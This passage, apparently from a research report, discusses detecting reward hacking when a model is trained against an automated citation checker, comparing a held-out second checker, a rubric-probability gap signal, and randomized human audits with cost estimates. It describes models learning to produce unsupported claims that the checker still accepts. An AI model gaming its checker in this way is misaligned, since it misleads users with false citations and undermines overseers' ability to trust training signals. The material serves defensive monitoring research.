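Developers can score a sample of answers with a second checker that isn't used in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel, and stop training when the two checkers' scores diverge. This takes fewer resources than using the better checker throughout, but the gap between the scores will look too small if both checkers miss the same errors. The second checker also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly choose the version of the model that scores best on it.

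Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that doesn't require a second checker. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. Tracking the gap could save money on monitoring, but nobody has shown that it works for citations.

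**Human audits.** Moya and colleagues prove that wrong answers the checker accepted cannot be identified from the training record alone, however complete it is. The checker would have given the same reward if those answers had been right, so training would have proceeded the same way and left an identical record. Identifying the errors therefore requires outside information. In their experiments, labels from audits of some accepted answers were enough to correct the training, reducing accepted errors and increasing correct answers. Their theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but citation checkers often do.

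Detecting the problem is cheap by comparison. People auditing 200 accepted claims from the table should find about 15 unsupported ones before training and 43 after, a difference far too large to be chance. At about $1 a label, an audit of this size every 25 steps of a 400-step run would cost about $3,200. Each audit has to sample claims at random from the current version of the model, because earlier versions make a different mix of errors. A person who compares only the claim and the passage would also approve the answer about Red Bull, so auditors have to spend some of the budget checking whether the claims are true.
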